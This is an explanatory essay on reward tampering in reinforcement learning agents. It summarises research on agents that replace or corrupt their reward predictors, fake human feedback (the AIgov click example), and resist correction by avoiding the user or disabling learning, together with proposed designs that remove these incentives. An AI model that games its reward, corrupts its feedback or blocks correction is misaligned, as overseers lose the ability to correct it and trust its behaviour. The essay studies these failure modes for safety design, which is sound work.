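After this replacement, people's feedback no longer affects the reward. They would have to notice the change and restore the old program some other way, just as they would with a fixed function. Everitt and Hutter also consider an agent that corrupts its predictor so that it stops learning but keeps its current scores. This agent has the same unsolved problems as one with a fixed function, though its rewards may look normal for a long time.

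An agent with a fixed reward function can interfere with the reward signal, the function or its own sensors. If the reward function is learned, the agent can also interfere with the training data, the people who supply it and what those people see. It may therefore be able to train the predictor to give high scores without changing the predictor's code.

Another difficulty is that the agent may become more intelligent than the predictor. A chess program cannot outsmart a fixed rule that checks for checkmate, however strong it becomes. Predicting human wishes is harder than checking for checkmate, and an agent that improves only itself may learn to fool the predictor. Upgrading the predictor as well could help, but Everitt and Hutter warn that some agents would resist an upgrade because it changes what they will pursue later. Their warning concerns agents that plan for such changes and judge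 the future by their present goals. A pure reward maximiser would resist an upgrade only if it expected lower rewards afterwards, as it should if it currently earns its rewards by fooling the predictor.

A learned predictor has its clearest advantage over a fixed reward function when the agent fools its own sensors, for instance with a delusion box. As long as the agent cannot touch the human data, people can teach the predictor to give the trick a lower score, and the agent then has to do something useful or find another trick. How well this works depends on how fast the predictor learns and how easily the agent finds new tricks. Suppose useful work gives a reward of 0.6 per step, a trick gives 1, and people correct each trick after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trick gains the agent only about 1.6 in total. Permanently replacing the predictor with one that always returns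 1 gains it 4, before subtracting any reward lost in installing the replacement. Quick human correction therefore makes sensor tricks less attractive but doesn't reduce the gain from replacing the predictor.

Designers can build some protection against sensor tricks into a fixed reward function. Everitt and Hutter show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function that sees the whole history of actions and observations can reward that policy alone, but they concede that programming the policy directly would usually be easier. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, which requires the model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while drying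 their hair. Both methods require designers to get the function right before the agent starts, whereas people can teach a reward predictor about tricks nobody foresaw.

### What a corrupt reward reveals about the intended one

People can correct a predictor only if their data contains enough information. If they supply only a number for the agent's present situation, the predictor cannot distinguish a good situation from a bad one in which something has raised the number. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem mathematically to find out whether even an agent that tries to maximise the intended reward could work out what that reward is.

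They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each state has an intended reward. They add a corruption function C, which turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward in state s = C(s, intended reward in s)

For example, a shower might short-circuit a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot reads the maximum reward whenever it is in the shower. C turns every intended reward into 1 in the shower state and leaves rewards unchanged in uncorrupted states. The same model covers software bugs and other errors that the agent did not cause.

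Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the amount of intended reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the intended reward function from the start. By their no-free-lunch theorem, if every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. If a state's intended reward is x in one world, it is 1 − x in the other, and the mirror world's corruption function cancels the difference, so the observed rewards are identical. An agent cannot tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total intended reward of G over t steps in one world, it collects t − G in the other.

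Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the first world would collect a total reward of 90 and the worst 10. In the mirror world these policies swap totals, so the best total there is also 90. An agent that collects 70 in the first world has a regret of 20 there, but it collects 30 in the mirror world and has a regret of 60. An agent's worst-case regret is lowest when it collects 50 in each world, which gives a regret of 40, half the worst policy's regret of 80.

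For the robot, this means the high reward in the shower may be false, but so may the reward for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and intended reward. The theorem shows that designers have to assume something about how rewards can go wrong. It is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that an agent will usually do badly.

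Everitt and colleagues show that a reward maximiser can do badly even under some natural assumptions: at most a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. They construct a class of environments in which the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that designers have not guaranteed to be safe. With 100 such states, this is a loss of about 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

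An agent that tries to infer and maximise the intended reward does just as badly, for almost any initial beliefs. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best to it. In one of the possible environments, the agent would make the same observations, but that state would be the worst and a state with the lowest observed reward would be the best. This can happen with only two corrupt states.

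Choosing at random can help. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those with high observed reward and stays there. If a fraction f of the states is corrupt and the other assumptions hold, its average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √f)²

which is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt.

This protection largely disappears if the agent can replace its reward function. The state must then include which function is in place, so every ordinary state has a copy in which the constant function is running and the observed reward is 1. Up to half of all states may therefore be corrupt, which raises the bound to about 0.91. Feedback about states other than the current one can give the agent better evidence if enough of it comes from uncorrupted states.

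The no-free-lunch theorem also doesn't account for an agent that can read its reward function's code, as the agent in the 2018 report can. The code won't reveal the intended reward if the designers made a mistake, but it does let the agent work out, before replacing the function, how the current one would score the replacement.

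## Scoring plans with the present predictor

An agent has little reason to replace its predictor if it scores every plan with the predictor it holds now. Everitt and Hutter call this design current-RF optimisation. The agent repeats four operations at every step:

1. Predict the future that each available plan would lead to.
2. Score each predicted future with the present reward function, even if the plan would put another function in place.
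3. Pick the plan with the highest total score and take its first action.
4. Start again at the next step with whatever reward function is then in place.

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter put this agent's objective beside that of an ordinary reward maximiser:

ordinary reward maximiser: Σ γᵏrₖ

current-RF agent: Σ γᵏRₜ(actions and observations up to step k)

Both sums run over all steps k, where rₖ is the reward the agent receives at step k and Rₜ is the reward function it holds at the present step t. The two sums are equal as long as the function never changes and nobody overwrites a reward. If a plan replaces the function, the upper sum includes the rewards that the replacement would give, and the lower sum leaves them out. The agent's next action can change Rₜ₊₁ and every later function, but not Rₜ, which is already set.

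For a learned predictor, Rₜ is the present predictor together with the data it has received so far. Comparisons that people supply later will change the scores the agent uses from then on, but they do not affect the present calculation.

Theorem 20 of the 2018 report concerns histories in which the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. A reward maximiser counts any such history as optimal, however it came about. A current-RF agent counts it as optimal only if the present reward function would also score it 1 at every step. This excludes any tampering that the present function scores below 1.

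Low scores for tampering deter a current-RF agent but not a capable reward maximiser. The current-RF agent uses its present predictor to score the whole plan, including everything that happens after the predictor is replaced, so it can't avoid the penalty by replacing the predictor.

The present function may still be wrong, and the agent will then pursue the wrong thing. The agent can also gain by tampering with its sensors, for instance with a delusion box, unless the present function gives that plan a low score.

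### The three-step example again

In the earlier example, honest work earns 0.6 per step, replacing the predictor takes three steps without reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The present predictor assigns zero reward to idling.

| Plan | Total reward received | Total by the present predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 6 |
| Replace the predictor, then idle | 7.29 | 0 |
| Replace the predictor, then keep working | 7.29 | 4.37 |

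The last figure is 0.9³ × 6. A reward maximiser prefers either kind of replacement to honest work, and a current-RF agent prefers honest work to both.

Raising the discount factor does not reverse the result. If replacement takes k steps, the present predictor scores replacing and then working at γᵏ times the total for honest work, which is always lower. At a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 58.2 for replacing first and 60 for honest work. The difference comes entirely from lost working time, and replacement brings no gain to offset it. If replacement took no time, the two plans would tie.

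Whether the agent favours replacing its reward predictor depends on what it expects to do afterwards. If the new predictor always returned the same value, the agent would have no reason to keep working.

### Two ways to plan for a changed function

A TI-considering agent predicts how a changed reward function would change its own later actions. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present function would govern all of them. Everitt and Hutter's 2021 revision gives pseudo-code for both. In simplified form, with t for the present step and m for the last one, the TI-ignoring agent does this:

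```
for each possible policy:
    predict the states from t+1 to m if the agent follows it throughout
    add up the scores that the present function gives those states
take the action recommended by the policy with the highest expected total
```

The ordinary reward maximiser runs almost the same program, except that it predicts the rewards themselves instead of predicting states and scoring them.

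The TI-considering agent has to work backwards:

```
for each step k, from m down to t:
    for each possible state, reward function and action at step k:
        predict the later states, using the later choices already recorded
        add up the scores that the function held at step k gives them
    record the best action for each state and reward function
take the action recorded for the present state and reward function
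```

The program starts at the last step, where only one choice remains, and computes what the agent would do under each reward function it might then have. One step earlier, it uses those results to predict the effect of changing the function. By the time it has worked back to the present, it has computed how each possible change would alter the agent's behaviour.

In the three-step example, the TI-ignoring agent assumes that it would keep working after replacing the predictor, so it scores the replacement at 4.37. The TI-considering agent predicts that it might idle afterwards, so its score is somewhere between 0 and 4.37. Both agents keep the predictor. If the replacement took no time, the TI-ignoring agent would score both options at 6 and might replace the predictor by chance, while the TI-considering agent would still predict a likely loss from replacing it.

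This kind of foresight does not help an ordinary reward maximiser, because such an agent aims for a high sum of received rewards, whichever function computes them. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend planning for changes mainly in combination with current-RF optimisation.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter compare the designs in their gridworld, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area by walking into them. At each step it receives

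(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1. The initial settings mistakenly favour rocks, the user's square corrects them, and other squares let the agent flip them itself. The user stands directly below the agent's starting square, and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the agent can avoid the user only by taking a detour.

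The ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn +1, then gathers both.

The TI-considering agent predicts that a correction would make it gather diamonds, which its current reward function penalises. So it takes the detour around the user, leaves the settings unchanged and gathers rocks.

The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. It assumes it will keep gathering them whatever happens to the settings, so a detour around the user's square would only waste time. It walks over the square, which changes its reward function, and from then on it gathers diamonds.

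Suppose each agent delivers one object of every kind that its final settings reward:

| Agent | Delivers | Reward received per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | One rock, one diamond | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | One rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent earns less of the intended reward than the agent that tampers, because it protects a mistaken reward function. If the function's initial settings had been right, the agent would have gathered diamonds and avoided the squares that could corrupt those settings.

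The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor seeks correction, so its success depends partly on where the user stands. It would have kept gathering rocks if the user had been in a far corner.

### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a TI-considering agent can safely have complete freedom to rewrite itself. In their model, the agent can adopt any new goal or decision rule at any step. Its goal is a utility function that scores histories of actions and observations between 0 and 1.

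Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 in every situation. What it does next depends on how it plans:

- An agent that scores the future with its future utility function will use the command. Everitt and colleagues call it hedonistic, and warn that afterwards it may care only about surviving.
- An agent that scores the future with its present function, but ignores the effect on its later moves, is indifferent. It might use the command, or damage its own hardware, by accident.
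- An agent that uses its present function and predicts its later moves will not use the command, because a version of itself that scores every move at 1 would win fewer games.

If the last of these agents starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function (Theorem 16). To prove this, suppose a new policy would choose worse actions after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so installing that policy would lower its expected total utility, and an optimal agent will not install it. The same argument applies at each later step.

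Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), showing that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain will never do so. Everitt and colleagues also allow changes that tie with doing nothing. Such an agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but none of its changes lead to worse actions. Designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, which might also deter useful changes.

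The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows which of its actions modify it and how. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function don't depend on the modifications themselves. The guarantee covers only the history that actually occurs, so a new policy may be bad in situations the agent will never reach. The theorem also doesn't cover false observations, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports the state of the board.

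Perfect planning is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the result fails for imperfect agents. They considered agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future wrongly. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that started with the right goals can gradually lose them.

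Discounting makes this kind of mistake easy. At a discount factor of 0.9, rewards from 50 steps ahead onwards add at most about 0.05 to a total that can reach 10, so an agent whose estimates are off by 0.1 might accept a change that ruins all its work after that point.

### Why an agent might freeze its predictor

Theorem 16 measures harm by the agent's original utility function. People may want that function to change, especially if it is a predictor meant to keep learning. Every new comparison alters what the agent will pursue later, so a TI-considering agent has a reason to stop the comparisons from having any effect.

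Suppose the agent's current work earns 0.6 per step by the present predictor. People are about to teach the predictor to favour different work, which the present predictor scores at only 0.4. The agent can prevent this by spending three steps without reward on disabling the predictor's learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present predictor gives these totals:

accept the correction: 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4

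disable the learning: 0.9³ × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 4.37

The TI-considering agent disables the learning. If disabling it took four steps, the total would be 3.94 and the agent would accept the correction instead. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would be willing to take up to 40 steps to disable the learning.

The agent can stop the predictor from learning by corrupting it or by incapacitating the people who supply its data. Because of this risk, Everitt and Hutter advise against ever giving a TI-considering agent a predictor that scores plans using only the data received so far.

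A TI-ignoring agent in the same situation expects to continue its current work even if people correct the predictor. It scores accepting the correction at 6 and disabling the learning at 4.37, so it lets the correction happen.

Unfortunately, the same calculation applies if an attacker is about to install a different predictor. The TI-ignoring agent scores doing nothing at 6, and any time spent on defence lowers the total. It also takes no special care to avoid accidents. Everitt and Hutter point out that damage to an agent's goals is often worse than damage to its sensors or motors. A robot with broken sensors or motors usually just stops being useful, but one with a corrupted goal may work against its original purpose.

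TI-ignoring agents have other weaknesses:

- They don't plan for corrections they could foresee. If such an agent knows that people disapprove of stealing, but its predictor hasn't learned this yet, it may steal until new data stops it.
- They may waste effort by changing course. In the gridworld, an agent could push rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds.
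- They have no reason to improve their own software or hardware, because they do not count the benefit to their later decisions.
- They may build helper agents that people cannot correct. A correction to the main agent's reward function does not automatically reach its helpers.

The choice of design depends on whether designers worry more about a mistaken predictor or about accidents and attackers. Choosing the TI-considering design may also be hard to reverse, because a TI-considering agent would resist being converted into a TI-ignoring one. A TI-ignoring agent would not resist the opposite conversion.

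Some designs let the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent either learns the intended reward directly or uses the reward function people would have taught it had it followed a safe policy. Both approaches require further assumptions about the human data.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives remain. For a TI-considering agent, the diagram contains the path

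action → later reward function → later action → state of the world → reward by the present function

This path gives the agent a reason to influence its later reward functions. If the three assumptions below hold, its only reason to do so is to preserve the present one. The diagram for a TI-ignoring agent lacks the path, so that agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function. This result requires only the assumptions that the function is private and state-based.

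A reward function is **private** if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is not private if others can read it, since the agent might then install a more cooperative reward function to persuade them to work with it. A reward predictor is also not private if developers use its scores to decide whether to deploy the agent.

An **uninformative** reward function gives no information about how the world will behave. If the function is informative, a TI-considering agent may change it to learn something from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent has no such motive, because it plans as if it would never see its later reward functions.

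Scoring is state-based, meaning that the score for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step, not on which reward function is in place by then. If a predictor counted the agent's own later rewards as evidence of good work, it would give a high score to a future in which a constant function returned 1 at every step, and the agent would again have a reason to install such a function.

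Everitt and Hutter concede that the assumptions may not hold fully in many settings. A learned predictor is especially unlikely to be uninformative, because the people who train it react to the world, and their data may show what they know about it.

### Separating prediction from evaluation

To score a plan with its present reward function, an agent must predict what the plan will lead to. Model-based agents can do this because they learn an explicit model of their environment. Model-free agents usually learn only a single number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the total reward to come. That number combines what will happen with how it will score, and the agent can't separate the two. Everitt and Hutter called a model-free version of current-RF optimisation an interesting open question.

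Ordinary model-free training also reinforces whatever earned reward, including an accidental replacement of the predictor, however low the old predictor would have scored it.

Some model-free algorithms do resemble TI-ignoring or TI-considering agents in how they treat their later actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) compares two standard ones. After each action, both move their estimate for it towards a target:

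Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest estimate for any next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × the estimate for the next action actually taken

If something changes the agent's next action, Sarsa's target changes but Q-learning's does not. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about the best behaviour while the agent behaves differently, and Sarsa is on-policy. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter saw an apparently clean divide between off-policy algorithms, which ignore such changes, and on-policy algorithms, which take them into account. Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) showed that this divide does not hold in general. One on-policy version of Sarsa eventually behaves like Q-learning.

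Neither algorithm performs current-RF optimisation. Both targets include the reward the agent receives, so either algorithm can learn to tamper once tampering has led to high reward.

### Versions in working systems

Several recent agents have the separate state and reward predictors that current-RF optimisation needs. *TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on planning agents, describes how systems such as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 use a learned model to generate possible futures, then compare them by predicted rewards or values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, also lists models that predict the next state separately from models that predict the next reward.

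But having separate parts isn't enough. If an agent's experience includes tampering, a model trained to predict the rewards it receives will learn to predict high rewards after tampering. The agent should instead use its present reward function to score the futures it predicts. Training a language model with a reward model is further from this design, because it makes answers that scored well more likely and doesn't require the language model to compare predicted futures.

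The closest working version comes from Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They wrote that earlier work had discussed the idea but had not tested it in practice. Their method, MCVL, controls which experiences an agent learns from. An experience consists of a situation, an action, the reward received and the situation that followed. If the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's own reward model predicted, MCVL

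1. makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it;
2. predicts how each copy would behave;
3. scores both predictions with the agent's present reward model and value estimates;
4. keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score.

One test used a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that changes the reward for each rock from −1 to +10, although people still want diamonds. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. The MCVL agent did about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward, even though it had no access to that reward. Opryshko and colleagues found the same pattern in all seven environments, four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs in each.

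They also tried giving rejected experiences a large negative reward instead of discarding them. This worked less well because the copies also learned from the penalties, so they no longer showed where a new experience would lead, which made the check less reliable.

Agents whose reward model was frozen after initial training, without any checks, matched the agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven environments. They failed where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while actual performance collapsed.

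MCVL needs initial training on experiences without any reward hacking. Without this training, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. In one gridworld, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough for all ten runs. If the agent's estimates of intended performance are accurate to within ε, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy worse by at most 2ε, but ε is not guaranteed to be small.

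Most of the tests also used the environment's true dynamics to predict what the copies would do. A learned model worked in the one gridworld where Opryshko and colleagues reported trying it. In another gridworld, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and MCVL prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the model tracked the real state of the tomatoes. This is the sensor problem that Theorem 20 leaves open. The checks made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

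MCVL has the same difficulty with correction as the TI-considering agent. If the initial reward model favours rocks, learning from a correction would produce behaviour that the present estimates score lower, so the check could reject the correction as if it were tampering. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences.

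## Corrupting the predictor through its training data, and the remedies

A current-RF agent gains little by overwriting its reward predictor, because it scores every plan with its current predictor. But the predictor keeps learning, so designers must also decide which training data should count when the agent scores a plan. If the agent counts data it expects to receive later, it can raise a plan's score by arranging for that data to be favourable.

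AIgov, the city government in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, corrupts its predictor's training data when it submits residents' feedback to itself. Suppose it must choose between repairing the roads, which is worth 0.6 whatever residents think, and building a tram line, which is worth 1 if residents want it and 0 if they don't. The predictor initially assigns a 50% probability to residents wanting the tram line, so it scores that option at 0.5.

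The predictor assumes that every click for the tram comes from a different resident, and that such a click is twice as likely if residents want the tram. Each click therefore doubles the odds that they want it. After seven clicks the odds are 128 to 1, or about 99%. AIgov can plan to click seven times, build the tram and get a score of 0.99. Its clicks carry no information about residents, so the tram is still worth only 0.5 on average, less than the roads.

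### Direct and indirect incentives

An agent's incentive to corrupt data is direct if the purpose is to make the predictor give higher scores, as with AIgov's fake clicks. Any other reason for a plan that corrupts data is an indirect incentive. For instance, AIgov might shut down part of the network to save electricity, which also stops complaints from reaching the predictor.

Everitt and Hutter make the distinction exact by comparing two policies that lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, but to different data. If the agent values one policy more than the other, it has a direct incentive.

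They illustrate both kinds with a predictor that works like a lookup table. It stores the rewards people have given for particular histories and returns the latest entry. Suppose the intended reward is always below 0.5, and the agent can add an entry at every step that gives its current history a reward of 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that counts future data expects a total discounted reward of less than 5 if it leaves the table alone and 10 if it adds the entries.

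The indirect case starts when the agent takes an action that accidentally adds an entry giving the maximum reward for repeating that action. At the next step the entry is already in the table, so even an agent that ignores future data has a reason to repeat the action, and it may keep doing so forever. Everitt and Hutter consider an indirect incentive dangerous mainly when it reinforces itself like this. Otherwise the agent will eventually switch to a policy that doesn't alter the data, and people can then correct the predictor.

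Designers could make the predictor learn more slowly, so that corrupt data takes longer to have an effect. But this also slows down people's corrections when the agent fools its sensors.

### Three ways to score a plan

Everitt and Hutter describe three reward functions that an agent can build from the same predictor. In each, the agent predicts the actions and observations up to some future step k, and the predictor scores them. The functions differ only in the data after the vertical bar:

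stationary: RP(actions and observations up to k | data received so far)

dynamic: RP(actions and observations up to k | data received so far and data expected under the plan)

counterfactual: the average of RP(actions and observations up to k | d), where d is the data that a default policy would have produced

The stationary function removes a TI-ignoring agent's direct incentive to corrupt the training data. Future data doesn't appear in the formula, so two plans that differ only in their data get the same total reward (Theorem 26). The theorem doesn't cover TI-considering agents, which may still have an incentive to stop the predictor from learning.

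An agent with a stationary function also sees no value in finding out what people want. Because its goal changes whenever data arrives, it may never finish anything. Everitt and Hutter compare such an agent to a person who keeps making dentist appointments and cancels each one at the last moment because something else seems more pressing.

With the dynamic function, the agent plans for what the predictor will learn, so it can drop a plan that it expects people to object to. It can also protect its predictor from accidents without resisting correction, since its goal already includes the corrections it expects. But it has a direct incentive to corrupt the predictor's training data, as in the example of the seven clicks. Ordinary model-free agents are closest to this design, because each reward they learn from comes from the predictor as trained up to that step.

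The counterfactual function uses the data that people would have supplied if the agent had followed a default policy from the start. For example, AIgov's default might be to hold a poll and otherwise leave the web page alone. Its actual clicks then don't affect the score, and the agent has no direct incentive to corrupt the data, whether or not it plans for changes to its reward function (Theorem 29). This works with any kind of predictor, but the agent must be able to work out what would have happened under the default policy.

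That takes a lot of computation because, in principle, the agent must simulate the default policy at every step and train the predictor on the simulated data. The default policy must also produce useful data. If it would never have led anyone to mention trams, AIgov's belief stays at 50% even if thousands of residents write in asking for one. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that seeks out information or acts at random.

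### Why a Bayesian agent cannot plan to shift its beliefs

The fake clicks worked because the predictor wrongly attributed them to residents. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if residents want the tram) / (probability of the evidence if they don't)

For the naive predictor, the fraction is 2 for each click. But AIgov knows that it will click seven times whatever residents want, so both probabilities are 1, the fraction is 1, and the belief stays at 50%.

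Real evidence can change a Bayesian agent's belief, but the agent can't predict in which direction. Suppose AIgov can hold a poll that gives the right answer 80% of the time. It expects a yes half the time, which would raise its belief to 80%, and a no half the time, which would lower it to 20%. The average is still 50%. Under any plan, the agent's present belief in a hypothesis equals the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities.

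Everitt and Hutter therefore propose merging the predictor with the agent, so that a single set of beliefs covers both the world and the intended reward:

RP(actions and observations | data) = Σ P(R | actions, observations and data) × R(actions and observations)

The sum runs over every reward function R that might be the intended one. The 2018 report calls this an integrated Bayesian reward predictor, and the 2021 revision of the later paper calls the approach direct learning. An agent that uses direct learning with the dynamic function has no direct incentive to corrupt its data (Theorem 27).

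The table shows how AIgov scores three plans under each design. Following the poll means building the tram after a yes and repairing the roads after a no. The counterfactual version assumes that the default policy holds the poll.

| Design | Repair the roads | Click seven times, then build the tram | Hold the poll and follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Dynamic, naive predictor | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.7 |
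| Dynamic, integrated Bayesian predictor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Counterfactual | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The 0.7 is the average of 0.8 for a tram after a yes and 0.6 for roads after a no. Only the naive dynamic design favours the fake clicks. The stationary design favours repairing the roads without asking anybody, while the Bayesian and counterfactual designs favour the poll.

In the 2021 revision, Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams to reach a similar result. Under assumptions much like those for current-RF agents, a direct-learning agent's only possible instrumental goal for people's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. Designers usually want this, although an agent might also get information by interrogating people by force.

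Direct learning has practical problems too. Full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable, and designers lose the convenience of a separate module. A deeper problem is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how people's data relates to that reward. Designers have to specify this relation, for example by assuming that people usually choose the option they prefer. If they forget that the agent might have produced the data, the agent will be as easy to fool as the naive predictor. If they get the relation wrong in another way, the agent may dismiss a correction as uninformative.

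The type of data also matters. If people provide only a numerical score for the current situation, a Bayesian agent may prefer a corrupt situation even though it has no incentive to corrupt anything.

### The corruption test

Designers may prefer to keep a separate predictor that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but trusts all its data. The agent usually knows more than such a predictor, so it can forecast how a plan would change the predictor's beliefs. Everitt and Hutter use this forecast as a test. For every possible intended reward function R, they compare

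- the predictor's present belief in R;
- the belief in R that the agent expects the predictor to hold later, if the agent follows the plan.

The agent may use only plans for which the predictor's expected later belief equals its current belief. AIgov's fake clicks fail this test because they would move the predictor from 50% to 99%. The poll passes because it is equally likely to move the predictor to 80% or 20%, so the expected later belief is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. An agent that keeps to a strict version of this test has no direct incentive to corrupt its data (Theorem 28).

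However, the test can also reject honest plans. Suppose AIgov has read the local newspaper and is certain that residents want the tram. It then expects a yes result from the poll with a probability of 80%, so the predictor's expected later belief is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, and an honest poll fails the test. If the agent can always foresee what the predictor will learn, there may be no plan that passes.

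One way to improve the test is to compare the plan with a default policy instead of the present belief. If the default policy is to hold the poll, the expected belief is 68% under both the plan and the default, so the poll passes the test.

### Uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study more generally how an agent can influence the process that teaches it its reward function. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. A banker's career earns a reward of 10 and a doctor's earns 1.

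If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent expects to learn the same reward function on average whatever policy it follows.

They also define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only help it learn those facts. If the parents always agree, the child's process has this property, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

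Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of each answer is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the career the child ends up believing in still depends on which parent the child asks, rather than on any fact about the world.

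A chess example shows how an agent could exploit this. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The two possible reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, still have a 50% chance each, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A test that compares only average beliefs would not detect the swap.

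If the learning process is riggable, the agent may even choose an action that lowers its reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, since it can then get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to use counterfactuals to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that they will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can influence this process by writing the function itself. It can't do so if they instead tell it to maximise the function that they would have written had they never turned it on.

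They tested this in a small gridworld with money to the north of the agent and a stethoscope to the south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent averages the two reward functions until it visits a parent, then adopts that parent's answer. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother, whose answer counts as correct in this experiment.

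| What the agent knows | Standard agent | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Visits neither and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Visits the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

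When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking because the answer would lower its rewards. It scores 4.9 for taking the money, by its own averaged reward function. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, since its default policy is to visit the parent whose answer counts as correct. In a real system, designers would have to choose a default policy without knowing whose answer is right.

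Uninfluenceable learning also limits human control. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers have to get much of it right in advance. Everitt and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for new data but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process itself. If the process causes trouble, people can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

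### Decoupled feedback

Without a direct incentive to corrupt its training data, an agent can still do so by accident, then repeat the action because the predictor trained on the corrupt data rewards it. Everitt and Hutter's main remedy is decoupled feedback, human feedback about situations or actions other than the agent's current ones. A reward button doesn't provide decoupled feedback, because each press concerns the agent's current situation. An agent that has tampered with the button also controls the only evidence of the tampering.

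With decoupled feedback, residents could train the predictor not to reward a government for voting for itself, even if AIgov has never tried it. Stories give more protection than comparisons between past clips, because stories can also describe things that have never happened. The predictor can also compare data from several sources, or withhold a high reward from a situation that looks good until data from a more trusted situation confirms it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2017 that with enough decoupled data, an agent can infer the intended reward even if some of the data is corrupt.

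In the lookup-table example, an early entry that gives the corrupting action a reward of 0 would discourage the agent from trying it. More entries about what happens after the action would discourage the agent from repeating it after taking it by accident. But Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always imagine a more powerful action that overwrites enough of the earlier entries.

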